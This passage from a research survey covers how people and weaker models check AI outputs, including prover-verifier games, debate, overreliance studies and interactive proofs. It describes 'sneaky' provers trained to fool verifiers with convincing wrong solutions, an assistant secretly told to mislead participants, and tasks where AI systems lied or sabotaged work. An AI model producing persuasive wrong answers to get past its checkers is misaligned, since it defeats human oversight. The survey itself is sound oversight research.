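*Position* (2026) proposes rewarding a model when its behaviour matches its reasoning. In the email example, the program would find the factor cited as decisive in the reasoning, the misspelled link, and correct the spelling. The model would earn the reward if its label then changed as its reasoning implied. A false but attractive explanation would usually earn no reward, because the reward depends on what the model does after the correction. The method could still miss unmentioned influences, since it tests only the factors cited in the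 reasoning.

### Evidence that stands on its own

Some answers come with evidence that is convincing whether or not the model's account of itself is true. Bowers and Ludäscher (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether N = 474,397,531 is prime. It wrote a short program to look for divisors and answered yes. Pressed for something they could check independently, it produced a *Pratt certificate*, which consists of the prime factors of N − 1 and a suitable number a:

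- N − 1 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³, and a = 46,305,020.
- Dividing a^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1.
- Dividing a^((N−1)/p) by N does not leave a remainder of 1 when p is 2, 3, 5 or 251.

Together these facts mean that the powers of a leave N − 1 different remainders when divided by N, none of which shares a factor with N. Only a prime number has that many such remainders. Anyone can verify the certificate with a modest amount of arithmetic, and the result doesn't depend on how Claude found a or whether it described its search honestly.

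Most questions have no such certificate. For a medical diagnosis, Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating the model's explanation as an argument for a doctor to evaluate, and judging it by whether it is *actionable*, meaning it helps people make better decisions. They also maintain that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These positions seem to conflict, but the third row of the fractions table suggests when each applies. A doctor who can check the cited symptoms and test results can use a sound argument for a diagnosis even if something else led the model to it. But a patient who can't check them has to rely on the model's explanation being faithful.

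## Whether disclosed reasoning helps readers catch errors

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. For example, an AI's argument for a diagnosis helps a doctor only if it makes the diagnosis easier to check. An explanation can do this without faithfully describing how the model reached its answer, and a faithful description doesn't always make the answer easier to check.

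### A maze and a lung scan

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. The AI is asked whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit, and it answers yes and draws one. Finding a route may take a long search, but anyone can follow the drawn line and see whether it crosses a wall. Like the Pratt certificate for a prime number, the line is convincing no matter how the AI found it.

A line drawn through a maze can show that a route exists, but it can't show that there is none. If the line crosses a wall, a different route may still exist, so the person has to search the maze themselves. If the AI answers that there is no route, it has nothing to draw. A small change to the question can also make the drawing nearly useless. If the maze has three exits and the AI has to name the nearest, a route to one exit doesn't show that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that drawing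 the shortest route to each exit would help, although the person would still have to trust that each route was the shortest.

Suppose an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a shadow as its reason. The radiologist can see the shadow but still has to decide whether it is cancer, which was the original question. If the AI highlights a mark outside the lung instead, the radiologist knows the reason is bad. But the patient may still have cancer, so the radiologist has to read the scan from the beginning.

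Highlighting part of a text can be enough to let readers check an AI's answer on one task but not on another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can check the answer from that sentence alone. If it calls a film review positive and highlights some praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may end by calling the film terrible.

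Some arithmetic shows how much a checkable explanation can add. Let m be the AI's accuracy and h the person's. If the person has no way to tell when the AI is wrong, their best policy is to rely on whichever of the two is more accurate. If they can always tell, they can accept the AI's right answers and work out the rest themselves, which gives an accuracy of:

m + (1 − m)h

In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that labels only 10% of images correctly raises one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and another's from 50% to 55%. An AI that labels 70% correctly would raise the first person's accuracy to 94%. These figures assume that people are as accurate on the images the AI gets wrong as on the ones it gets right.

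Fok and Weld compared this theory with 29 published results on people making decisions with AI advice. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five cases, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They found no such gain in 21 of the other 24. The remaining three showed a gain, but people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

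Fok and Weld's account may fit the studies so well partly because they decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already public. They classified two of the studies differently even though both used multiple-choice questions about long texts. The test is also demanding because a person working with the AI has to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. An explanation could help a reader catch some errors and still fail this test if the AI was much more accurate than the reader to begin with.

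### Scoring a justification

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measure the effect on readers more directly. They define *error verifiability* as how well a model's justification lets a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and they calculate it in four steps:

1. A reader sees a question and the model's answer, without the justification, and accepts or rejects the answer. Call this the unaided verdict.
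2. A reader sees the question, the justification and the answer, and gives an aided verdict.
3. The researchers sort the answers into four cells, according to whether the answer was right and whether the unaided verdict was right.
4. They work out the share of aided verdicts that are right in each cell. The mean of the four shares is the score, v_bal.

Two readers who make no use of the justification show why the score has this form:

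| Answer | Unaided verdict | Reader who accepts everything | Reader who repeats the unaided verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted (mistake) | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Rejected (mistake) | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Accepted | 1 | 1 |
| **v_bal** | | **0.5** | **0.5** |

If 90% of a model's answers were right, a reader who accepted them all would be 90% accurate by the ordinary measure. On v_bal the same reader scores 0.5, the same as guessing at random. To raise that score, a justification has to correct some of the reader's mistaken verdicts without making as many correct ones wrong.

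### Students and grader models

Zhu and colleagues tested 19 undergraduates on 40 answers to competition mathematics problems, half of them wrong. All the students had passed a screening test. Each student judged eight answers with a justification and eight without, and had up to four minutes per answer and no paper or calculator. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them.

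That difference is about four verdicts out of roughly 145 in each condition, so it could easily be chance. The study makes a large benefit from justifications unlikely for readers like these, who could evidently solve many of the problems themselves, but it doesn't show that justifications do harm.

Three small language models judged the same 40 answers with and without a justification. The justification raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8% when they had to reply at once, but only from 85.0% to 90.8% when they could reason first.

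Zhu and colleagues used these three models as the readers for all their other measurements, because collecting that many human verdicts was impractical. The models agreed with the students moderately well (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). In the main experiments, the models could reason before giving the unaided verdict but had to give the aided verdict at once. The researchers chose this arrangement because it matched the students best, but letting the models reason in both conditions matched them nearly as well and would have been a fairer comparison. Some of the measured harm from justifications may come from the models' lack of time to reason before the aided verdict.

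### Accurate models with convincing mistakes

Across seven models and five benchmarks, the more accurate models tended to have the lower scores. The contrast is clear on GSM8K, the set of school word problems. OLMo2-7B is a small open model, and DeepSeek-V3 is a much larger one:

| Answer | Unaided verdict | OLMo2-7B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 0.469 | 0.073 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 0.723 | 0.263 |
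| Right | Rejected | 0.886 | 0.950 |
| Right | Accepted | 0.962 | 0.991 |
| **v_bal** | | **0.760** | **0.569** |
| **Model's accuracy** | | **75.4%** | **95.9%** |

DeepSeek-V3's justifications led the readers to accept nearly every answer. They accepted about three in four of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected without a justification.

A user would still do better with DeepSeek-V3. Out of 1,000 such problems, it gets about 41 wrong, and these readers would accept 30 to 38 of them, depending on how the wrong answers divide between the two cells. OLMo2-7B gets about 246 wrong, and they would accept 68 to 131. A low v_bal means reading the justification adds little protection, so the user relies almost entirely on the model's accuracy.

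One exception to the trend is Llama 4 Maverick, which was right 90% of the time on the competition problems and also had the highest v_bal of the seven models, 0.833. Part of the trend may also have little to do with how the models write. An accurate model fails mainly on hard problems, where three small models would struggle to find the mistake in anyone's solution. A few of its correct answers may also have been marked wrong because of mistakes in the answer key.

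Zhu and colleagues also followed two small models through training. Each model first learned from example answers, then from pairs of answers with one marked as better, a step called preference training. For Tulu 3.1, preference training raised accuracy on the school problems from 65.9% to 82.2%. But the readers' score on hard-to-spot wrong answers, those the unaided verdict had accepted, fell from 0.717 to 0.602. The researchers suggest that preference training made all the answers more fluent and so removed clues that had helped readers spot the wrong ones.

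That drop of 0.115 is weak evidence. The paper reports 0.656, 0.506 and 0.424 for the finished version of Tulu 3.1 in the same cell on the same benchmark in three different analyses, so a change of that size could be noise. The pattern across both models and all four benchmarks is more convincing. In all eight comparisons, preference training made readers worse at rejecting the easier wrong answers and better at accepting right answers that they had rejected unaided. They became more likely to accept both kinds of answer, much as Wen's raters did after RLHF. These effects partly cancel in v_bal, which fell on the school problems and rose slightly on the other three benchmarks.

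### Why rewording isn't enough

The researchers next tried to improve the justifications by rewriting them, leaving the answers unchanged. Three of the rewrites changed only the style, turning the justification into numbered steps, formal prose or a shorter text. On the school problems, all three lowered v_bal for every model tested, by up to 0.080. On the other benchmarks, the effects were mostly small and inconsistent. These results would be expected if the readers lacked information, which a change of style does not supply. For example, if a solution adds two prices when it should subtract one from the other, numbering the steps does not correct the error.

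The researchers also ranked each model's answers by its confidence and rewrote the least confident ones in more tentative language, but this didn't work either. If the least confident answers had been the wrong ones, rewriting only some of the answers would have worked best. In most cases, rewriting all of them or none worked best, and the gain was usually below 0.02.

Both rewrites that worked added information. For mathematics, a model compared the solution with several other attempts at the same problem, noted where they disagreed, and rewrote the justification to flag the doubtful steps. This raised v_bal for all three models on both mathematics benchmarks, by 0.024 to 0.083. Most of the improvement on the school problems came from higher scores on wrong answers. For Tulu 3.1, the score on hard-to-spot wrong answers rose from 0.424 to 0.606.

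Comparing attempts did not reliably help with factual questions, where the changes ranged from −0.069 to +0.036. If two attempts at a calculation disagree at a particular line, a reader can redo that line, but when two attempts disagree about a fact, neither text shows which is right. Like semantic entropy, comparing attempts also misses a mistake that appears in every attempt.

For factual questions, the researchers therefore used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an outside checker. They split the justification into single claims, had the model judge each one, and inserted a visible note after any claim it judged wrong or could not verify. For example, if a biography described Mary I as Anne Boleyn's daughter, the reader might see a note that her mother was Catherine of Aragon. On the two factual benchmarks where they tried this, v_bal rose for all three models, by 0.026 to 0.086.

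This repair effectively puts a grader model's verdict inside the justification, so it can be only as reliable as the grader. Both repairs also keep the original answer even when the notes contradict it. That makes sense in an experiment on justifications, but a product should correct the answer when it finds a mistake. The students never saw the rewritten versions, so all the evidence that either repair helps comes from language models.

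### Plans, sub-questions and plain steps

People may be more sensitive to layout than language models are. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of presenting reasoning, with 50 participants recruited in university classes. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems in all six formats:

- a direct answer with little or no reasoning
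- plain step-by-step text
- five separate solutions and a majority vote
- a plan, followed by its execution
- a series of smaller sub-questions
- a general template, applied to the problem

The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 got right in every format. They then planted one error in some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Participants had to pick the faulty step, say there was no error, or say they couldn't tell. Afterwards they chose the format they had found most helpful, though five saw no difference.

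| Format | Preferred by | Noticed the planted error | Picked the right step | False alarms on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |
| Plain steps | 11 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 |
| Majority vote | 0 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 |
| Plan | 13 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 |
| Sub-questions | 11 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 |
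| Template | 7 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

Nearly half of the participants preferred a plan or sub-questions. Participants noticed that something was wrong 92% to 96% of the time in every format, counting "couldn't tell" as noticing. The formats differed most clearly in how often participants found the error. Those who picked a step nearly always picked the right one in plain text, but only a little over half the time in a plan or a template. A plan describes each operation before carrying it out, which may make it harder to decide where the mistake began.

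Lim and colleagues conclude that the formats people prefer are worse for checking. That seems right for plans but doubtful for sub-questions, where participants found the faulty step almost as reliably as in plain text. Sub-questions produced more false alarms than plain text, but the difference (five in 24 against two in 26) is too small to rely on. Participants also seem to have had some idea of what helped them, since plain text got the most votes (16 of 50) for making incorrect steps easiest to detect.

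These people caught far more errors than Wen's raters did, even when Wen's raters were checking answers from before RLHF. One reason is that the problems had only about four steps each. Another is that each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some with a planted error and some without. Anyone who had already read a correct version could recognise a wrong number without checking the reasoning. This would explain why participants noticed 25 of 26 errors in the direct answers, which gave them little or no reasoning to inspect. The experiment therefore can't measure how often people would notice an error if they saw only one solution.

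### Training a model to be easy to check

A developer can train a model to write solutions that are easier to check, rather than rewriting finished ones. Researchers call this property *legibility*. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI first rewarded a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made more mistakes than they did with the model's earlier solutions.

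The researchers then tried a *prover-verifier game*, an idea that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. The prover is a language model that writes solutions, and the verifier is a much smaller one that scores them. In the main experiment, the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by the computing used to train it. The training runs in rounds:

1. **Train the verifier.** It sees solutions to problems with known answers and learns to score the correct ones higher than the incorrect ones.
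2. **Train the prover in two roles.** In its "helpful" role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In its "sneaky" role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. **Repeat.** The prover's new solutions, including the sneaky ones, join the verifier's training material, and both models start again from their original state.

The reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of attempts at the same problem:

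| Verifier's score | Solution fits the role | Solution doesn't fit the role |
|---|---|---|
| Above average (V′ > 0) | V′ | −V′ |
| Average or below | −1 | −1 |

A convincing wrong solution therefore costs the helpful prover reward and earns it for the sneaky one. RLHF has no such counterweight.

Ideally, the verifier accepts all of the helpful prover's solutions, which are all correct (a = 1 in the acceptance formula), and rejects every wrong solution that a sneaky prover could write (b = 0). Kirchner and colleagues prove that a stable outcome of the game has these properties if the prover can produce any possible solution. Real models only approximate this, but over successive rounds the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier.

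The contractors took no part in the training, but as the rounds of training went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, those solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct. The sneaky solutions seemed to become harder for people to judge, but that result comes from a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed.

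The helpful prover was more legible but solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the two models' accuracies as 60% and 80%, respectively.

Whether it is worth accepting lower accuracy for solutions that are easier to check depends on the reader. Suppose readers can't follow the solutions of a model that is right 80% of the time, so they accept 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Then 80% of the answers they accept are correct. With a model that is right 60% of the time but easier to follow, suppose they still accept 90% of the right answers but only 20% of the wrong ones. Then about 87% of the accepted answers are correct, but readers accept only 62 of every 100 answers instead of 90. The trade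 is worthwhile only if a person can deal with the questions whose answers were rejected.

Kirchner and colleagues studied the method on only one set of easy problems with known answers, and they expect it to be less useful where such answers are too hard or expensive to collect. The results also depended on the verifier's size. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read, and a verifier ten times smaller than the one in the main experiment made training unstable. The researchers couldn't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

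They also suspected that much of the tax was avoidable. Their prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, so they suggested training one model to solve the problem and another to write up the solution. Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a *solver* only to get correct answers. A *translator* then rewrites the solver's solution so that a small verifier can check it, and loses reward if it changes the answer. A sneaky translator, which has access to the right answer, writes convincing arguments for wrong ones.

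On school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, so translation lost almost no accuracy. A prover trained in the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. But that prover could not reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of its poor result. The models were also small and old by 2026 standards. Over the rounds, the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but no human readers tested them, and the experiments with numbered steps suggest that tidier text isn't necessarily easier to check.

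Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" when it keeps the solver's answer, even if its reasoning is entirely different. That is acceptable by Fok and Weld's argument, as long as the reader can check the new reasoning. The harder problem is that the solver gets 43% of answers wrong, and the translator has to write those up too. During training, the translator loses reward when it makes a wrong answer more convincing than its other attempts at the same problem do. In use, nobody knows which answers are wrong, so the reader depends on the translator having learned to leave mistakes visible.

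## How well people check AI outputs with AI assistance

Making mistakes visible helps only if someone looks for them, and people checking AI outputs have limited time, attention and knowledge. These limits matter more as outputs get longer and more technical, so researchers have tried giving the checker an AI assistant. The assistant improves checking if it helps the person reject wrong outputs, but it can do harm by making them more willing to accept outputs whether or not they are correct.

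### The verification burden

Karen Feigh, a Georgia Tech engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, describes the *verification burden* as the time and mental effort a person spends finding out whether an AI's output is accurate and appropriate (*Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden*, Kansas Press Association, 2026). Someone writing a report can usually tell when it is finished, but someone checking one has to decide what to check and when to stop without knowing whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like.

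Suppose 30% of a model's reports contain a serious error, and a careful reading finds the error half the time. A report that passes one reading still has an 18% chance of containing a serious error. The chance falls to 10% if it passes a second reading and 5% if it passes a third. Each reading takes as long as the one before but lowers the chance by less. The real figures would probably be worse, because a person who has missed an error once is likely to miss it again.

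If only 2% of reports contain an error, 99 first readings out of 100 will find nothing. Feigh points out that such checking can feel unproductive and that people gradually become less vigilant when a system usually performs well. Airport security inspectors similarly miss rare threats more often than common ones. So people may check a more accurate model less carefully, which would cancel some of the benefit of its accuracy.

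A person who finds an error has to correct it and then check the correction. Research that Feigh cites found that people are less likely to fix a mistake in an AI's suggestion when the fix takes more effort. In a 2025 trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI help but believed it had made them faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the trial still shows that people can misjudge how much time AI saves them.

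### Fewer corrections behind a steady average

Shi, Christ and colleagues (*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, 2026) tested whether people can correct a model's mistakes and whether AI help makes them better at it. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some items were factual or reasoning questions. For others, raters judged whether an AI had lied, made an unsafe plan or secretly sabotaged a task.

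Three people judged each item without help, three with one kind of AI help, and three with another kind. The most common answer in each group counted as the group's answer. The researchers chose tasks on which a model had scored below 70%, to leave room for improvement, so the scores don't show how accurate models are in general.

Without help, the groups were right on 62.5% of items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. They often made different mistakes. Out of every 1,000 items, the results were roughly:

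| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 498 | 127 |
| **People wrong** | 155 | 220 |

Someone who could always pick whichever answer was right would score 78.0%. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Google's Gemini's, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they fall on exactly the same items. A person's judgement therefore gave a better chance of correcting a model than the other model's answer did.

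In one kind of help, Sonnet suggested up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. The suggestions appeared in random order, and raters couldn't see which one Sonnet preferred. Overall accuracy hardly moved, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%. But the average hides two large changes in opposite directions:

| Items, out of 1,000 | People right without help | People right with suggestions |
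|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right (653) | 498 (76.3%) | 546 (83.6%) |
| Sonnet wrong (347) | 127 (36.7%) | 71 (20.6%) |
| **All** | **625** | **617** |

People gained 48 right answers on items Sonnet could already answer and lost 56 on items Sonnet got wrong. The gains add nothing if Sonnet's answer is available. The losses matter much more because people were asked in order to correct Sonnet. Someone who always chose correctly between Sonnet's answer and the person's would now score about 72.5%, down from 78.0%.

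This looks like *overreliance*, which means accepting a model's wrong output because the model gave it. On lie-detection items where Sonnet's preferred suggestion was wrong but another was right, raters who picked from the list of three suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. The raters didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they must have found the wrong answer or the reason for it more convincing.

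In the other kind of help, Gemini divided the task into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The work was often split very unevenly. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

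The effects varied widely between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently. Suggestions lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on factual questions that normally need a web search. The assistant had no web search, so some of that fall probably came from poor advice. But both kinds of help also lowered accuracy on detailed plans that were unsafe, from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with suggestions and 84.9% with divided tasks.

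The comparison is observational because Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people to them at random. The groups may therefore have differed in skill, but that would not easily explain the main result, because less skilled raters should do worse on all items, including those the model gets right. The program that read the answers also discarded about a quarter of the unaided responses on one dataset because of their format, which made the divided tasks look much more helpful than they were until the researchers corrected the error.

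### Choosing between a person and a model

Because AI assistance made people's errors more like the model's, an organisation might leave its checkers unaided and use a program to choose between each person's answer and the model's. Researchers call this *routing*. Compared with always using the model's answer, routing gets one more item right each time it chooses a person's correct answer over the model's wrong one, and one fewer each time it chooses a person's wrong answer over the model's correct one.

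The program has to be very good at telling when to use the people's answer instead of Sonnet's. In the unaided results, only the people were right on 127 of every 1,000 items, and only Sonnet was right on 155. Suppose the program picks the people's answer on 60% of the 127 items and 40% of the 155. Compared with always using Sonnet's answer, it gains 76 right answers and loses 62, which raises accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, while perfect choices would raise it by 12.7.

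Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and type of help, with several routing rules for each. Even when they counted only the rule that did best on the test items, routing scored 0.3 points lower on average than using the better of the two sources alone. The available signals were too weak for routing to help. The AUROC was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's, and 0.64 for agreement among the human raters. Rescaling the scores improved their calibration but didn't reliably make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

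The researchers also had a language model read each question and decide whether to send it to a person, using patterns from an earlier study of where people do better than AI. This did no better than using the AI alone. Routing by the model's confidence also prevents people from correcting the model when it is confidently wrong, because it keeps the model's answer in those cases.

### Learning when an assistant is unreliable

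*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from experience how far to trust an assistant. In four experiments, participants, mostly psychology students, answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant running GPT-4.5 and chose again. The assistant had secret instructions to argue for a particular answer.

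The assistant argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions or on none of them. In the third experiment, the last question was the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The assistant now argued for the wrong answer, whatever its record. Some participants saw only a one-line hint giving the assistant's answer. The researchers also decided at random who would learn the correct answer after each question. The table shows how many participants switched to the wrong answer at the end:

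| | Assistant right on the first four | Assistant wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, a conversation with an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of participants, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. The gap could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer bad advice, but they evidently had trouble recognizing it. With feedback, they learned to tell the difference between good and bad advice after four questions.

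Feedback also caused some errors. Two-thirds of the participants who had learned that their assistant was reliable gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of when the assistant contradicted it. A good record, like a calibrated confidence score, shows that an assistant is usually right, but not whether a particular answer is right. Someone who uses the record as a reason to stop checking will accept the assistant's rare mistakes.

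Participants had high trust in the assistant from the first question, and their trust fell only when feedback showed that the assistant was wrong. In the fourth experiment, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time, while human advisers did so 65% of the time.

People could sometimes detect bad advice for themselves. The first question they discussed was one they had answered with high confidence. Across the first two experiments, the assistant persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it on this question when it argued for the truth, and 57% when it did not. On final questions where participants were unsure of their answer, the assistant was about as persuasive either way. In the acceptance formula, a and b were then nearly equal, so a person's agreement was little evidence that the assistant was right.

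An ordinary assistant doesn't have instructions to mislead and is seldom wrong four times in a row, so these figures don't measure how often people get misled in practice. But people probably need feedback in other settings too. Jones and colleagues note that people often ask AI about things they can't judge, and that the consequences of bad advice may take years to appear or have several possible causes. An employer could provide some feedback by mixing in outputs with known errors and telling the checkers afterwards which ones they missed.

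### Explanations, evidence and critiques

Shi's assistants offered answers, which a person can simply adopt. Explanations can also lead people to adopt an answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a fact-checking study by Si and colleagues in which explanations from a language model made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. Feigh cites another study, in which AI reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones. Both results fit the finding that a justification can be persuasive without having much error verifiability.

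An assistant can instead supply evidence and leave the conclusion to the person. When Jain and colleagues tried this in fact-checking, people relied too much on the AI if they saw its explanations and labels, but their trust was better placed if they saw only its search results and evidence. Shi and colleagues, whose project Jain also led, consider this approach a promising place to start. The likely reason for Jain's result is that people can agree with a verdict without reading anything else, but have to read evidence to use it. Evidence can still mislead if the assistant leaves out whatever contradicts its answer.

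Another approach is to ask people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues found that measures like this, which make people think before accepting an AI's answer, reduced overreliance more than explanations did. They also make checking take longer.

A *critique* lists possible faults in an output, so the checker knows where to look. According to Zhang and colleagues, Saunders and colleagues found that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. But a person with this help may still add nothing to what the model can do alone. OpenAI's CriticGPT, which looks for mistakes in code, improved people's performance, but Shi and colleagues report that people using it did no better than the model by itself.

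A model can also suggest what to investigate. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 paid freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and its argument, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that the answers were usually but not always right. Half the freelancers also got a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. For one Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, the list suggested looking up the words for "cry" and "scream".

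The guided group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so after many hours of paid research, neither group did better than someone who copied GPT-4's answers. Both groups also became more confident in those answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues suspect *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes. After reading a plausible answer, people may look for pages that agree with it. Experts had judged that at least some of the suggested questions could lead people to GPT-4's mistakes, so a lack of useful suggestions can't fully explain the result.

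### Debate

If people look mainly for support for the answer they have seen, showing them the case against it might help. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a more ambitious version of this in 2018, called *debate*:

1. Two copies of a model receive the same question and defend opposite answers.
2. They take turns to argue, and each can attack specific claims that the other has made.
3. A judge who knows less than the debaters reads the exchange and picks an answer.

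The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one when an expert opponent is looking for weak points. Suppose the question is about a long passage the judge has no time to read. One debater quotes a sentence in which a character promises to return. The other quotes a later sentence in which the character admits the promise was a lie. The judge can answer the question by checking those two sentences, without having to read the whole passage to find them.

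According to Zhang and colleagues, experiments by Michael, Khan and Kenton and their colleagues in 2023 and 2024 found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In these experiments, the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In Michael's experiments with human advisers, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser had withheld the relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate can present.

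Other results are less favourable. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that a single round of argument did not help people answer hard reading questions. Shi and colleagues conclude from the research that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, such as the contents of a passage that only they can read.

The adviser in those comparisons was also wrong half the time, so a judge who always trusted it would score 50%. A real model may be right far more often, so Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to argue for. Recchia and colleagues report that debate then had no consistent advantage overall. The judges, which were weak language models, did better with debate when the stronger model was wrong and worse when it was right.

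Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose judges with a single adviser are right 90% of the time when the model is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong, and debate changes these figures to 85% and 45%:

| Model's accuracy | Judges' accuracy with one adviser | Judges' accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 65% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 95% | 87% | 83% |

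With these numbers, debate helps when the model is poor but lowers accuracy when the model is good. It could still be worth using with a good model if missing one of the model's rare errors does much more harm than doubting a correct answer.

In a separate experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested a simple method related to debate on 192 people. Each person discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly three of them correctly beforehand. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other half, but the arguments had no statistically significant effect on how much people improved. People who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model had got wrong, without doing correspondingly worse on those it had got right. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so the result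 needs to be replicated.

Overall, participants were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model. They found the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong. In 20 of those cases, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, the participant had noticed a contradiction in the model's replies or pieced together the answer from them. But the overall figures imply that participants also gave wrong answers to roughly 100 of the 576 questions the model got right. Their questioning exposed real mistakes, but they couldn't reliably tell those mistakes from correct answers that seemed doubtful.

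A 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues had been more encouraging, because people talking to a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Some of the benefit probably came from people who gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise copied the model. That strategy will stop working once models know nearly everything their checkers know.

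Zhang and colleagues describe proofs that a dishonest model can't get a wrong answer accepted. The proofs are by Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024) for debate, and by Chen and colleagues (2026) for questioning a single model. A computer program does the checking and asks a human for only a few judgements. The proofs treat those judgements as the definition of a correct answer, so they don't cover the mistakes that people made in these experiments.

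### Questioning a model as an interactive proof

Zhang and colleagues ask when a person who may make mistakes can question a single model and still have a guaranteed limit on the chance of accepting a false claim. They build on the *interactive proof*, an idea from computer science in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier, who asks questions and checks the replies.

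The main example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no clashes. Before questioning the model, the organiser lists every requirement for the schedule, such as Lee's two sessions not overlapping. The organiser then picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If Lee gives a talk from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, that check fails whatever the model replies.

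With J requirements and at least one clash, each random check fails with a probability of at least 1/J. The chance that a faulty schedule passes n checks is therefore at most:

(1 − 1/J)ⁿ

This guarantee is real but can be inefficient. If J is 20 and there is one clash, the organiser needs 59 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Checking all 20 requirements once would be quicker and would find the clash for certain.

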